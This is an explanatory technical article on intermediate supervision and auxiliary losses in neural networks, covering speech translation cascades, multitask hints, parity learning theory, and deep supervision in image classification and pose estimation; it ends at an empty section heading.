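# Intermediate supervision and auxiliary losses: between modular pipelines and end-to-end networks

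## What lies between a pipeline of modules and a single end-to-end network?

Intermediate supervision trains a neural network with labels for some middle part of the network as well as for its final output. For example, the builders of a network that turns English speech into written Japanese might also require it to produce an English transcript along the way, and penalise it for mistakes in either text. The penalty on the transcript is an auxiliary loss, which is a training loss added to the one for the final output. The technique lies between a pipeline of separately trained modules and a single network trained only with labels for its final output. Engineers use it in image recognition, speech, language models and self-driving cars.

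### How a network learns from a loss

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The calculation runs in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. All layers but the last are called hidden layers. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) explain in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* that they are called hidden because nobody can observe their outputs from outside. A hidden state is the set of numbers at a hidden layer for a given input. An output head is the small piece at the end that turns a hidden state into a prediction, such as a word or a steering angle, and one network can have several heads.

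Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient efficiently by working backwards from the output. At each layer, it starts with the effect of the layer's output on the loss and uses the chain rule to find the effects of the layer's weights and its input, which is the previous layer's output. This works for any chain of modules if each one is differentiable, meaning roughly that small changes in its input produce small, smooth changes in its output. A module that outputs a transcript does not meet this condition.

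### Cascade and end-to-end network

The older design for speech translation is a cascade of two separately trained models. At run time, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and passes only the finished transcript to a translation model. End-to-end training instead adjusts all parts of a system together, using gradients of a loss on the final translation, and the system need not produce a transcript.

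*Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (Sperber and Paulik, 2020) gives an example of what a cascade can lose. The English sentence "this is my niece, Lucy" can introduce Lucy to someone, or it can tell Lucy who somebody else is. Japanese needs two very different sentences for these meanings. Intonation distinguishes them in spoken English, but the transcript has the same words in both cases.

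In speech translation, advocates of end-to-end training argue that a cascade of modules loses information, compounds early errors, and trains its modules towards different goals. Advocates of cascades reply that transcribed speech and translated text are plentiful while speech paired with translations is scarce, so training the modules separately makes far better use of the available data. For driving, *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes that separate modules are easier to interpret and debug, but that tuning an object detector for average precision does not necessarily make the ride safe and comfortable.

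It is still disputed whether cascades or end-to-end systems translate speech better. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) describes a series of recent evaluation campaigns by the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation in which cascades again beat end-to-end systems. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) compared four systems with spoken output and found that their ranking depended on the measure. For translation into English, an end-to-end speech language model produced the best text, a cascade had the highest score based on speech recognition of the output, and the end-to-end systems sounded more natural.

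In practice, few systems are purely modular or purely end-to-end. Sperber and Paulik point out that most "end-to-end" speech translators reintroduce transcripts in training to make up for scarce data, and that this can also bring back some of the cascade's problems. Chen and colleagues stress that an end-to-end driving system can keep readable intermediate outputs, such as detected objects, while its builders optimise all of it together.

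### The combined objective

The usual recipe adds the losses up:

L = L_main + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …

L_main is the loss on the final output, each further L is the loss on one intermediate output, and each λ (lambda) sets how much that intermediate loss counts. If every λ is zero, this is ordinary end-to-end training. If the λ on the transcript loss is very large, the layers that feed the transcript head learn almost as they would in a plain speech recogniser.

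When an extra head is attached to layer K of a deeper network, its loss contributes gradients only to layer K and the layers below it (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision*). Those layers are updated by the gradient of the summed losses, and the layers above K by the gradient of the main loss alone.

An invented example shows how λ, the weight on the transcript loss, changes a training step. Suppose that, on one training example, a parameter in a lower layer has a gradient of +2 from the translation loss and −3 from the transcript loss, and the step size is 0.1. If λ = 0, the parameter falls by 0.2. If λ = 0.5, the combined gradient is 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0.5, and the parameter falls by only 0.05. If λ = 1, the combined gradient is −1, and the parameter rises by 0.1, which makes the translation of this example slightly worse to improve the transcript. If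 the two gradients had the same sign, the transcript loss would only make the step larger. A parameter above the transcript head with the same translation gradient would fall by 0.2 in all three cases, at least on this first step.

The terms are used loosely. Li and colleagues treat "deep supervision", "intermediate supervision" and "auxiliary supervision" as synonyms. It is more useful to keep "deep supervision" for the special case in which hidden layers, or successive refinement steps, learn to predict the final label. An intermediate transcript in a speech translation model is a different kind of target from the final translation.

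### Three ways to wire an intermediate output

The formula does not specify what happens to the transcript after the network produces it. Two systems with identical losses can differ completely in this, and a reader may draw quite different conclusions from their transcripts.

A **side head** is a small output layer, or in speech often a whole second decoder, that reads a hidden layer and produces the transcript. The translation layers read the same hidden layer but never receive the transcript, so deleting the side head after training leaves the translation exactly the same.

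Sometimes that property is the reason for using auxiliary outputs. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained a network to rank pneumonia patients by risk before the decision to admit them to hospital. The training records included 35 laboratory results that doctors usually obtain only after admission, so the network could not have them as inputs. Caruana instead trained the network to predict them as extra outputs, which were not needed at the time of the decision.

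*Consistent Transcription and Translation of Speech* (2020) notes that direct translators with an added transcript output may produce inconsistent transcripts and translations, because they generate the two independently at run time. A correct transcript at a side head shows that the words were decodable, meaning that a separate classifier could recover them from the hidden state. It does not show that the translation layers used them.

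In **fed-back prediction**, the later layers receive both the transcript and the hidden state it came from. Li and colleagues call this "deep supervision post encoding". A model can merge the two simply by concatenating them or multiplying them element by element. Sperber and Paulik's "triangle" models work this way, translating from both the speech and the transcript. So do the speech language models in *Listening or Reading?* (2025), which write a transcript and then a translation with the audio still available.

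Deleting the transcript at run time removes an input that the later layers always had during training. The translation may collapse, or it may hardly change because the hidden state already carried the necessary information. A collapse wouldn't prove that the layers rely on what the transcript says, since they were never trained without one and might fail for that reason alone. The architecture shows only that the transcript was available to them. A more informative test is to change the transcript, for example by swapping one word for another plausible one, and observe how the translation changes.

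A **bottleneck** is an intermediate output that is the only input to later layers. The transcript in a classic cascade is one, although the modules in a cascade learn separately. In image classification, the standard example is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone.

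A reader can infer more in this arrangement than in the others, because the input can affect the final output only through this one value. The translation is conditionally independent of the audio given the transcript. Sperber and Paulik identify this independence as the reason cascades lose the difference between the two Lucy sentences.

End-to-end training requires every step to be differentiable, which is hard to combine with a bottleneck made of words, because words are discrete. A slight change in a weight usually leaves the chosen words unchanged and occasionally replaces one with another, so the text provides no useful gradient to pass back. Sperber and Paulik mention estimators that might work around this, as well as an earlier approach that passes on the hidden states of the decoder that writes the transcript, instead of the words. This lets gradients pass through, reduces the damage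 from a misheard word, and can preserve intonation. But the translator then receives information that isn't in the transcript shown to the user. Much of what makes jointly trained intermediate outputs perform well also makes them harder to take at face value.

### Faithfulness, leakage and side channels

An intermediate output is faithful if it correctly shows what the later computation depends on. An accurate output isn't necessarily faithful, since a speech translation system may produce a correct transcript but base its translation on something else. A transcript with a mistake can still be faithful if the translation reproduces the mistake.

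Suppose a recogniser passes on probabilities instead of words, and gives "Lucy" a probability of 0.97 with one intonation and 0.94 with the other. The most likely word is "Lucy" both times, but a translator trained jointly with this recogniser could use the small difference to choose the right Japanese sentence. This is called leakage, which means that an intermediate prediction carries information beyond what its label contains. A side channel is any route by which information reaches the final output without passing through the supervised intermediate, such as the hidden state that travels alongside a fed-back transcript. A strict bottleneck rules out side channels, but information can still leak through the intermediate prediction itself.

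Mutual information puts a number on such things. Written I(A;B), it is how many bits knowing A tells one about B on average, and it is zero if the two are independent:

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. The conditional version I(A;Y|T) is how many bits the audio A adds about the right answer Y for someone who already has the transcript T. If the two meanings of the Lucy sentence are equally common and intonation always gives the meaning away, the audio adds exactly one bit. For a sentence whose words settle its meaning, it adds none.

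*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) predicts that on tasks where I(A;Y|T) is close to zero, a speech language model and a cascade built on the same language model will give the same answers, including the same errors. The experiments found equivalence only in clean audio, and its degree varied with the architecture. Under noise, cascades that used the recogniser Whisper did substantially better than every end-to-end model tested. Mutual information measures the information available in a signal, but a trained network may extract much less of it.

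### Hints, extra tasks and document readers

Adding further errors to the main one goes back at least to *Learning from hints in neural networks* (1990) by Yaser Abu-Mostafa, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology. That paper dealt with invariances, for example that an object stays the same object when it shifts across the picture. *A Method for Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1992) extended the method to any known property of the target function. If the function is odd, so that f(−x) = −f(x), then the error (g(x) + g(−x))² should be zero for a network g, and one can train g on that error at any x without knowing the correct answer there. Abu-Mostafa combined the errors in a weighted sum of the same form as the objective above, treated the ordinary training examples as one of the hints, and noted that the choice of weights is usually crucial.

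A popular account by Abu-Mostafa (1995) describes a test on forecasts of the dollar against four currencies. A true hint about symmetry raised trading profits in all four markets. A hint made of random information changed little, and a false one quickly made performance worse. The random hint serves as a control, and its result suggests that the gain came from the true hint's content and not just from adding an error term.

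These hints constrained the main output. Caruana credits Suddarth and co-workers, in 1990 and 1991, with injecting hints through extra outputs instead, which is much closer to intermediate supervision. An earlier paper by Caruana, *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time with Backpropagation*, describes the case where the extra task is itself a feature that the main task needs, and gives Abu-Mostafa's term for it, "catalytic hint". A transcript inside a speech translator fits that description well.

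Caruana's experiments made the approach widely known as multitask learning. In one, a small network steered along a simulated road using a strip of 32 pixels as input. It had eight extra outputs, including the positions of the road's edges and the number of lanes, which shared a hidden layer with the steering output. Its steering error was about 16% lower than that of the best network trained on the same images to steer alone, and 28% lower than the average for such networks. If anything, the comparison favored the single-task networks, since Caruana tried several sizes of them and only one size of multitask network.

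LeCun and colleagues started with a pipeline. Their document readers used one module to cut handwriting into candidate characters, a neural network to recognise them, and further modules to find the best reading under a dictionary or grammar. The modules exchanged graphs of scored alternatives, so the system could delay choosing among them and gradients could pass back from the final reading to the recogniser. For a pen computer, the team first trained the recogniser on isolated, labelled characters and then trained the whole system jointly on words, so the two losses were applied in sequence rather than summed. With a dictionary of about 25,000 words, joint training cut the word error rate from 4.6% to 3.2%.

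LeCun and colleagues' bank-check reader, which banks across the United States began using in 1996, gained much less from joint training. It read 82% of machine-printed business checks correctly at a 1% error rate, against 68% for its predecessor. They attribute the improvement mainly to a bigger recogniser with more training data, better use of grammatical constraints, and a design that was easier to tune. They write that joint training played only a minor part because it had adjusted only a small subset of the system's parameters.

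## Why can a loss on an intermediate output help a network learn?

There are at least five explanations for why labels for the middle of a network can improve its final output:

- The intermediate loss is closer to the lower layers, so its gradient reaches them through fewer steps.
- The extra task acts as a regulariser, which is anything in training that discourages a network from memorising its examples.
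- The extra task leads the network to features that the main task also needs.
- The labels add data, sometimes from examples that have no final label at all.
- The labels split one mapping that is hard to learn into several easier ones.

Several of these can operate at once, and many experiments do not separate them.

### Gradient paths, regularisation and shared features

Backpropagation multiplies many factors on the way down from the output, so the gradient that reaches the lower layers of a deep network can be very small. This was a serious problem for early deep image classifiers. An intermediate loss gives the lower layers a gradient that has passed through fewer layers, which helps only if those layers can learn something from the target. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) constructs a case where they cannot. The network must tell whether the number of ones among certain input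 bits is odd or even (a parity), and each layer can only compute sums of squares. If the parity involves more than two bits, a single such layer has zero correlation with the answer, so training it directly on the final label gives it no information. Training all the layers together worked in small experiments, although the gradient then had to pass through more layers.

The benefit of extra outputs could come from regularisation alone. They add noise to the gradient and take up some of the network's capacity, and either effect might improve results even if the extra labels were meaningless. Caruana tested this by shuffling the extra labels among the training examples, which keeps their overall distribution but breaks their connection to the main task. Shuffling removed the benefit in the road-following and pneumonia experiments, and in a third on recognising doors from a robot's camera.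 Caruana checked separately that restricted capacity did not explain the benefit, so on these problems the gain came from the information in the labels.

Caruana describes four ways in which that information can help, all of which arise because the gradients of the tasks add up at a shared hidden layer. Suppose that the main task and an extra task both need some feature F:

- **Data amplification:** if the two sets of labels contain independent noise, the network can average over both to learn F more accurately.
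- **Attribute selection:** a more accurate F makes it easier to tell which inputs matter for it.
- **Eavesdropping:** F may be easy to learn from the extra task and hard to learn from the main one. Once the extra task has produced it, the main task can use it.
- **Representation bias:** if several different solutions would suit the main task, joint training tends to find one that suits both tasks.

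A catalytic hint, such as a transcript label in a speech translator, is the simplest case of eavesdropping. Caruana confirmed each mechanism on problems designed for the purpose, so it remains open how much each contributes in practice. One result from the pneumonia data supports the role of shared features. Caruana also tried networks that predicted the missing laboratory results and used those predictions, or the hidden layers behind them, as inputs for judging risk, but these networks did not bring a comparable benefit.

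Extra labels can also substitute for extra examples. In a nearest-neighbour version of the pneumonia experiment, a learner trained without the laboratory results needed about 50% more patients to do as well as one trained with them. The benefit can be greater when intermediate labels come from separate, larger data sets, as transcripts often do in speech translation.

### The Pentomino experiments

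The best-known experiment on splitting a hard task is in *Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016). Each image was black and white, measured 64 × 64 pixels, and contained three simple shapes called pentominoes, which could be rotated or doubled in size. The network had to decide whether all three shapes were of the same kind. This combines the task of recognising each shape, regardless of its rotation and size, with the task of comparing the results. The comparison is easy by itself. A small network given the shape categories as input learned it perfectly within a few passes over the data.

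Nearly all the methods trained on the pixels stayed close to the 50% error of random guessing, even with 80,000 training images. The methods were support vector machines, decision trees, nearest neighbours, ordinary and convolutional networks, and networks that first learned features from unlabelled images.

They then built a two-part network. The lower part processes each of the image's 64 patches separately and produces 11 numbers per patch, enough for ten shapes and "empty". The upper part receives only those numbers and gives the answer. In the version with hints, the lower part was first trained to identify the shape in each patch, and the upper part was then trained on its output probabilities. The version without hints had the same design but was trained using only the final answers.

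| Training images | Test error with hints | Test error without hints |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

A larger version without hints reached 6.7% on 80,000 images after a long search for good settings.

The network without hints made no errors on its training images, so part of its problem was poor generalisation. But that can't be the whole explanation, because when Gülçehre and Bengio trained a similar network on more than a million images without repeating any, its test error was still 27.5%. They conclude that hints help with both regularisation and optimisation, the search for good weights.

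Another of their experiments shows that a network may need hints only briefly. They trained both parts with hints for a single pass over 40,000 images, after which the test error was 39%, and then continued with the final answers alone. The error was zero by the 18th pass. The same network trained from a random start did not generalise as well. The hints had apparently moved the weights to a region from which ordinary training could find the solution.

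Later work weakened the claim that this task needs hints. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved it from the final labels alone. Their network had 98.5% fewer parameters than the original and used four newer standard techniques, including the Adam optimiser and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs during training. Its error on the 80,000-image set was about 1%. They also designed a harder task, in which a network must decide whether eight symbols of four kinds can all be paired off. The image classifier ResNet-34 averaged 79% accuracy on it, while a network that sums evidence for each type of symbol across the image reached 100%, also without labels for the symbols. So intermediate labels are one way to supply missing knowledge about a task, but a better optimiser or a suitable architecture can sometimes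 replace them.

### Why parity is hard from the final label alone

For parity, researchers can prove how much the intermediate labels add. Suppose the label is the parity of 32 bits in a 64-bit input, and the network isn't told which 32. Flipping any one of those bits flips the label, so the values of only 31 of them give no information about it (the mutual information is zero). Finding most of the right bits therefore doesn't lower the network's loss.

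The gradient shows the same problem. Write the bits and the parity p(x) as +1 or −1, let f(x) be the network's output, and take half the mean squared error as the loss. Its gradient is

E[f ∇f] − E[p ∇f]

where E is the average over inputs and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Only the second term depends on which parity is the right one. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so no function can correlate strongly with many of them at once. If the target is one of N parities chosen at random, the average squared size of the second term is at most E‖∇f‖²/N. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, take this type of bound from *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 bits out of 64, so the informative part of the gradient is typically less than a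 billionth of the gradient's overall scale. Rounding errors can hide it.

The network can also be given labels for the running parity, the parity of the relevant bits so far. If the relevant bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, the running parity is 1, 1, 0, 1. Each value after the first is the XOR of the previous value and one new bit, where the XOR of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The first XOR combines two unknown bits, for which there are 2,016 candidate pairs. Every later step adds one unknown bit, with at most 62 candidates. The whole search involves fewer than 3,500 candidates, and each step can be checked against its own label.

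*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* reports a version of this with images. Each of k small images contained a line at a random angle, and the final label depended on the directions of all the lines. Networks that also had labels for a line's direction learned the task in 2,500 training steps. Networks trained with only the final label learned it with one or two images but failed completely with three or more, even after 20,000 steps.

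### The theorems and their assumptions

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that learning can succeed with intermediate labels. Earlier theory had mostly shown that it fails without them. Their theorem concerns the parity of an unknown half of d input bits. The intermediate labels form a tree: parities of pairs of relevant bits, then parities of pairs of those results, and so on up to the answer. With these labels, a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can reach any error ε > 0 in a number of updates polynomial in d and 1/ε. Without them, full gradient descent stays close to random guessing unless it makes exponentially many updates.

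The positive half assumes that the network is wide enough and that each intermediate result depends on only a few earlier items. The number of these items can't grow with d, because the resources needed for learning rise exponentially with it. The positive half also assumes training with teacher forcing, where the network receives the correct earlier results as input at each step instead of its own predictions.

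At test time the network has only its own predictions to work from, so errors can build up. Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates under teacher forcing. With 31 steps and an error rate of 0.1% per step, the final error rate is at most 3.1%.

They extend the result to every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time, by treating each logic gate of a circuit for that function as a labelled sub-task. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from final labels alone. But anyone who supplies a label for every gate must already be able to run the circuit, so the result is more relevant to tasks where people can label the intermediate results without knowing how to write a program that computes them, as they can with speech or images.

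Wies and colleagues also trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on the parity task. It learned the 32-bit version easily with intermediate labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million steps.

Kim and Suzuki proved the stronger result that a one-layer transformer learns any parity in a single gradient step, given intermediate labels, teacher forcing and somewhat more than d² examples. For each intermediate result, the gradient is clearly larger at the two positions that result depends on than anywhere else. A fixed part of their network already turns the average of two bits into their XOR, which makes the task easier because the network only has to learn which positions to attend to.

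Teacher forcing made a large difference in their experiments with 64-bit inputs. A model trained on the final label alone failed completely. A model trained on all the intermediate labels, but fed its own predictions, reduced the intermediate loss but never predicted the parity of 32 bits better than chance. It solved the task with teacher forcing, and a model without teacher forcing also solved it when later steps were blocked until the earlier ones gave informative outputs.

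More recent work shows that labels for intermediate steps can make a solution learnable even when the finished network outputs only the answer. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can first learn a hidden parity by writing out the steps, and then learn to give the answer directly as training gradually removes them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for a transformer with one layer for each level of the tree.

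A task can be difficult even when the relevant positions are not hidden. For the parity of all the input bits, where the network does not have to find which bits matter, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a much better learning bound with intermediate steps than without.

### Fewer examples or less computation

Intermediate labels can reduce the number of examples or the amount of computation a learner needs. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies how many examples a learner needs to infer a rule that is applied T times in a row. If the training data show every step, the number does not depend on T. If they show only the final output, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the family of rules.

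*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves an upper bound on this saving. For a chain of M steps and a target error ε, learning from final labels requires at most about 40M/ε times as many examples as learning from step labels to a stricter error target of ε/24. However, the proof uses a learner that tries every possible set of intermediate labels, which would take exponential time.

This helps to explain the parity results. Kim and Suzuki note that Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, recovers a hidden parity from roughly d examples with only final labels. The examples contain enough information, but gradient descent on an ordinary network does not extract it, with some exceptions. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) argues that gradient methods could probably learn parities from a carefully constructed starting point. Wies and colleagues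 also acknowledge that their negative result for parity does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which updates on small samples of the data.

### When intermediate labels do not help

A network can learn an irrelevant intermediate task perfectly without getting better at the main task. In the parity example, training on the XOR of two bits outside the hidden set would drive the intermediate loss to zero but leave the main task as hard as before. Even a related task can have mixed effects. When Caruana added a second measure of risk as an extra output to the pneumonia network, errors fell by about 11% among the 10% of patients at lowest risk, but rose slightly when the selection was widened to 40% or 50% of patients. Caruana advises testing extra tasks on each problem.

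A correct decomposition may also be too coarse. With a single label halfway through the 32-bit parity, the network must still find 16 unknown bits among 64, which leaves about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ possibilities. Wies and colleagues used a number of labelled sub-tasks that grows with d, and left open whether a fixed number could give a similar advantage. Small reductions in the number of unknown bits can still be worthwhile. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that certain networks need on the order of dᵏ⁻¹ gradient steps to learn a parity of k bits. Revealing one bit of a three-bit parity would then reduce the number of steps from about d² to about d.

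The theorems of Wies and colleagues and of Kim and Suzuki assume correct intermediate labels. Independent mistakes in the labels may average out over enough examples, but a consistent mistake teaches the network the wrong step. Correct labels can also differ in their steps, for example if annotators combine the bits in different orders. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) shows that when all the labels follow one fixed order, a number of examples proportional to log d contains enough information to identify the hidden bits. This number changes when the data mix several orders.

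Often nobody has intermediate labels, or even knows what the useful intermediate results would be. Gülçehre and Bengio hoped that their networks might discover the pentomino shapes from unlabelled images, but none of the methods they tried succeeded. Caruana's road simulator could generate extra labels automatically, but someone had to click on the edges and doorknobs in the door images.

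## What do losses on hidden layers do in vision networks?

Image classifiers use the simplest form of deep supervision. The correct label, such as "husky", is the target for the last layer and also for some of the hidden layers below it. Suppose a network has K stages, z_k is the hidden state after stage k, and a small classifier g_k reads that state. The loss is

L = ℓ(g_K(z_K), y) + Σ λ_k ℓ(g_k(z_k), y)

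where y is the correct label, ℓ is the error of one prediction, and the sum runs over the hidden stages, k = 1 to K − 1. The extra terms need no new labels, because y is the same in all of them. For the same reason, they can't add information about the task in the way that a transcript adds information to a speech translator. Any benefit has to come from how the network trains, for example from a shorter path for the gradient or from regularisation.

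### Deeply-Supervised Nets and GoogLeNet

Two papers from September 2014 made the method widely known in image recognition. One of them, *Deeply-Supervised Nets* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2014), attached a classifier to every hidden layer of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. Two measures keep the extra losses, called companion objectives, from dominating training. A companion loss counts only while it is above a threshold γ, so it stops affecting the network once the hidden layer is good enough. Its weight can also shrink towards zero as training proceeds.

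The network in Deeply-Supervised Nets borrowed its layer design from Network in Network and had a similar number of parameters. Its error on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, was 9.78%, against 10.41% for Network in Network. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, its error was 34.57% against 35.68%, and on the handwritten digits of MNIST it was 0.39% against 0.47%. The networks with and without companion losses both reached almost zero error on the MNIST training images, so the companion losses improved generalisation there, not the fit to the training data. The gain was larger with only 500 training digits, at 26%, but that comparison also changed the type of classifier.

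Lee and colleagues also argued that companion losses speed up training. If a hidden layer already separates the classes well, the layers above could copy its output, so a good solution for the companion loss can also be good for the final loss. They assumed that both losses are bowl-shaped near the best weights and share the same lowest point. If the final loss has a curvature of at least c₁ and the companion loss at least c₂, their upper bound on the squared distance from the best weights after T steps is proportional to 1/((c₁ + c₂)²T), compared with 1/(c₁²T) for the final loss alone. Comparing these upper bounds makes faster training plausible but doesn't prove it, and Lee and colleagues themselves describe the analysis as loose.

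Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, used only two extra classifiers. Their network, GoogLeNet, won that year's ImageNet classification contest, which had 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The extra classifiers read the hidden states after the 9th and 15th of the network's 22 layers with adjustable weights. Each classifier had a convolutional layer, a layer of 1,024 units and a prediction over the same 1,000 classes, and its loss had a weight of 0.3. The team discarded both classifiers after training.

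Szegedy and colleagues worried that gradients might not get through GoogLeNet's many layers. They also noted that much shallower networks did well on ImageNet, which suggested that features in the middle of a deep network should already distinguish the classes. They expected the side heads to help those features do so, strengthen the gradient and provide some regularisation. According to *Interflow* (2021), the side heads improved accuracy by only about 0.5%, and one of them did almost as well as two.

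In *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2015) used gradient size to decide where to attach a side head. They first trained a network with eight convolutional layers for 10 to 50 steps with only the final loss, and looked for the layer where the average gradient fell below 10⁻⁷. This was the fourth layer, so they attached the side head there. The weight on its loss started at 0.3 and decayed to zero. On ImageNet, the network's first choice was wrong for 33.8% of images, compared with 34.7% for a network that had the same structure at test time but whose builders had initialised it from a shallower trained network, the usual remedy at the time. Training with the side head took about five days instead of six.

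### Why the original case weakened

In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, a Google team that overlapped with GoogLeNet's, compared networks with and without side heads. The networks progressed almost identically until both had reached high accuracy. Near the end of training, the one with side heads pulled ahead and levelled off slightly higher. Removing the lower of GoogLeNet's two side heads did not harm the final result.

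This is hard to reconcile with the original explanation. If the side heads mainly carried gradients to layers that would otherwise receive too little, they should have helped most at the start, and the lower one should have mattered more. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the side heads act as regularisers. They reported that the main classifier did better when the side head contained batch normalisation, which added 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. That evidence is indirect, since a better side head might also help by sending down a more useful gradient. The timing of the benefit is stronger evidence against the original explanation than the accuracy gain is for regularisation.

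Meanwhile, other techniques dealt with vanishing gradients more directly. Suppose each of 20 layers halves the gradient on its way down. Less than a millionth of it then reaches the bottom. Batch normalisation keeps the signals from shrinking or growing steadily with depth. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output:

z_{k+1} = z_k + F(z_k)

If each hidden state is a single number, the gradient at z_k is the gradient at z_{k+1} multiplied by 1 + F′(z_k). Without the skip connection, the factor would be F′(z_k) alone. The 1 lets the gradient through even when F′ is close to zero, so the lower layers receive a usable signal from the final loss without any side heads.

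*Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) warns that side heads can also do harm: adding simple classifiers to the hidden layers of very deep convolutional networks may reduce accuracy. This is probably because low layers have to produce features such as edges and textures for later layers to combine, and a loss for predicting the class directly from a low layer can push it towards features that are less useful for that. Lee and colleagues had considered this risk in 2014 but saw no sign of it in their much shallower networks. A later variant, described in *Contrastive Deep Supervision* (2022), also trains the side heads to match the deepest classifier's predictions.

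In *Beyond the Final Layer*, a talk looking back on their method, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025) list residual networks and batch normalisation among the later approaches to better training, but still credit deep supervision with greatly relieving vanishing gradients in deep networks. They also describe it as a strong regulariser in shallower ones. They and the Google team may disagree mostly because they have different networks in mind. The plain eight-layer network of 2015 started from very small random weights, and its gradients were tiny. The Google networks trained just as fast without side heads early in training, so the side heads had little to fix.

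### Pose estimation: predictions that later stages refine

Deep supervision has a different role when a network makes a rough prediction and then refines it in later stages. The best-known networks of this kind locate a person's joints in a photograph. For each joint, the network produces a heatmap, a grid of scores for how likely the joint is to be at each position. The target is a heatmap with a small peak at the correct position.

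*Convolutional Pose Machines* (Wei, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2016) describes such a network with up to six stages. The first stage scores each position using a 160 × 160 pixel patch of a 368 × 368 image. It can often find a head or a shoulder this way, but it easily confuses an elbow with something else. The second stage receives image features and all the heatmaps from the first. It looks at a much wider area of these heatmaps, so a clear peak at the right shoulder can help it identify which of several weak peaks is the right elbow. Later stages repeat the process.

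The loss is the sum, over all stages, of the squared differences between predicted and target heatmaps, with equal weights. Wei and colleagues trained a three-stage version in four ways on photographs of people playing sports:

- all stages together, with a loss at every stage;
- all stages together, with only the final loss;
- one stage at a time;
- one stage at a time, followed by joint training with all the losses.

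The first method gave the best results. Training one stage at a time levelled off at a lower accuracy. Adding joint training brought the accuracy close to the best, but took longer overall. So the network benefited both from the intermediate losses and from letting later losses adjust earlier stages. Early in training, the gradients in the lower layers clustered tightly around zero without intermediate losses, but gradients varied much more at every depth when these losses were added. This directly supported the original argument about gradients. Wei and colleagues noted that residual connections also help with vanishing gradients and regarded them as complementary to intermediate losses.

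Accuracy rose with each added stage up to the fifth, and the sixth added little. On MPII, a large set of photographs of everyday activities, the full network located 87.95% of joints to within half a head's size, about six percentage points more than the next-best method.

The MPII training shows that an intermediate target can differ from the final one. The task is to mark one person's joints, but other people are often nearby, and the first stage uses too little of the image to distinguish their joints from the main person's. Its target heatmaps therefore marked the joints of the main person and everyone nearby, and only the later stages had to single out the main person's.

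In *Stacked Hourglass Networks for Human Pose Estimation*, Newell, Yang and Deng (2016) connected eight "hourglass" networks in a row, each with its own weights and heatmap loss. Each hourglass shrinks the image features from a 64 × 64 grid to a 4 × 4 grid, where a single filter can compare distant parts of the body, and then enlarges them again to place the joints precisely. Between hourglasses, a small layer converts the predicted heatmaps back into features. The network adds these to the features used to predict the heatmaps and to those from the previous hourglass.

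The position of a loss matters. In a single hourglass, a loss applied before the network shrinks its feature maps would act on features that describe only a small area. A loss applied after it enlarges them again would come too late for the network to revise its prediction using the whole body. Stacking hourglasses solves this problem, because each one ends with a prediction based on the whole image, which the next can revise. Newell and colleagues found that stacking helped without intermediate losses, that intermediate losses helped a single hourglass, and that combining the two worked best.

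They also compared networks with nearly equal numbers of layers and parameters, divided into two, four or eight hourglasses:

| Hourglasses | Accuracy halfway through | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.6% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| 8 | 87.1% | 88.1% |

Adding hourglasses also added losses, so the 0.7-point gain in final accuracy reflects both changes. Accuracy halfway through the network rose more, by 2.5 points. The second half of the eight-hourglass network improved accuracy by only one point, but some of its corrections were substantial. In one image, an early heatmap marked visible wrists, and the final heatmap instead marked a plausible position for the correct wrist, which was hidden.

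Pose machines and stacked hourglass networks both feed predicted heatmaps into later stages, but they differ in how much other information those stages receive. In a pose machine, a later stage receives only heatmaps from the previous stage, though it also takes input from the image. In a stacked hourglass network, hidden features also pass directly from one hourglass to the next, so an accurate heatmap halfway through the network doesn't show how much the second half relies on it.

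### Object detection and medical segmentation

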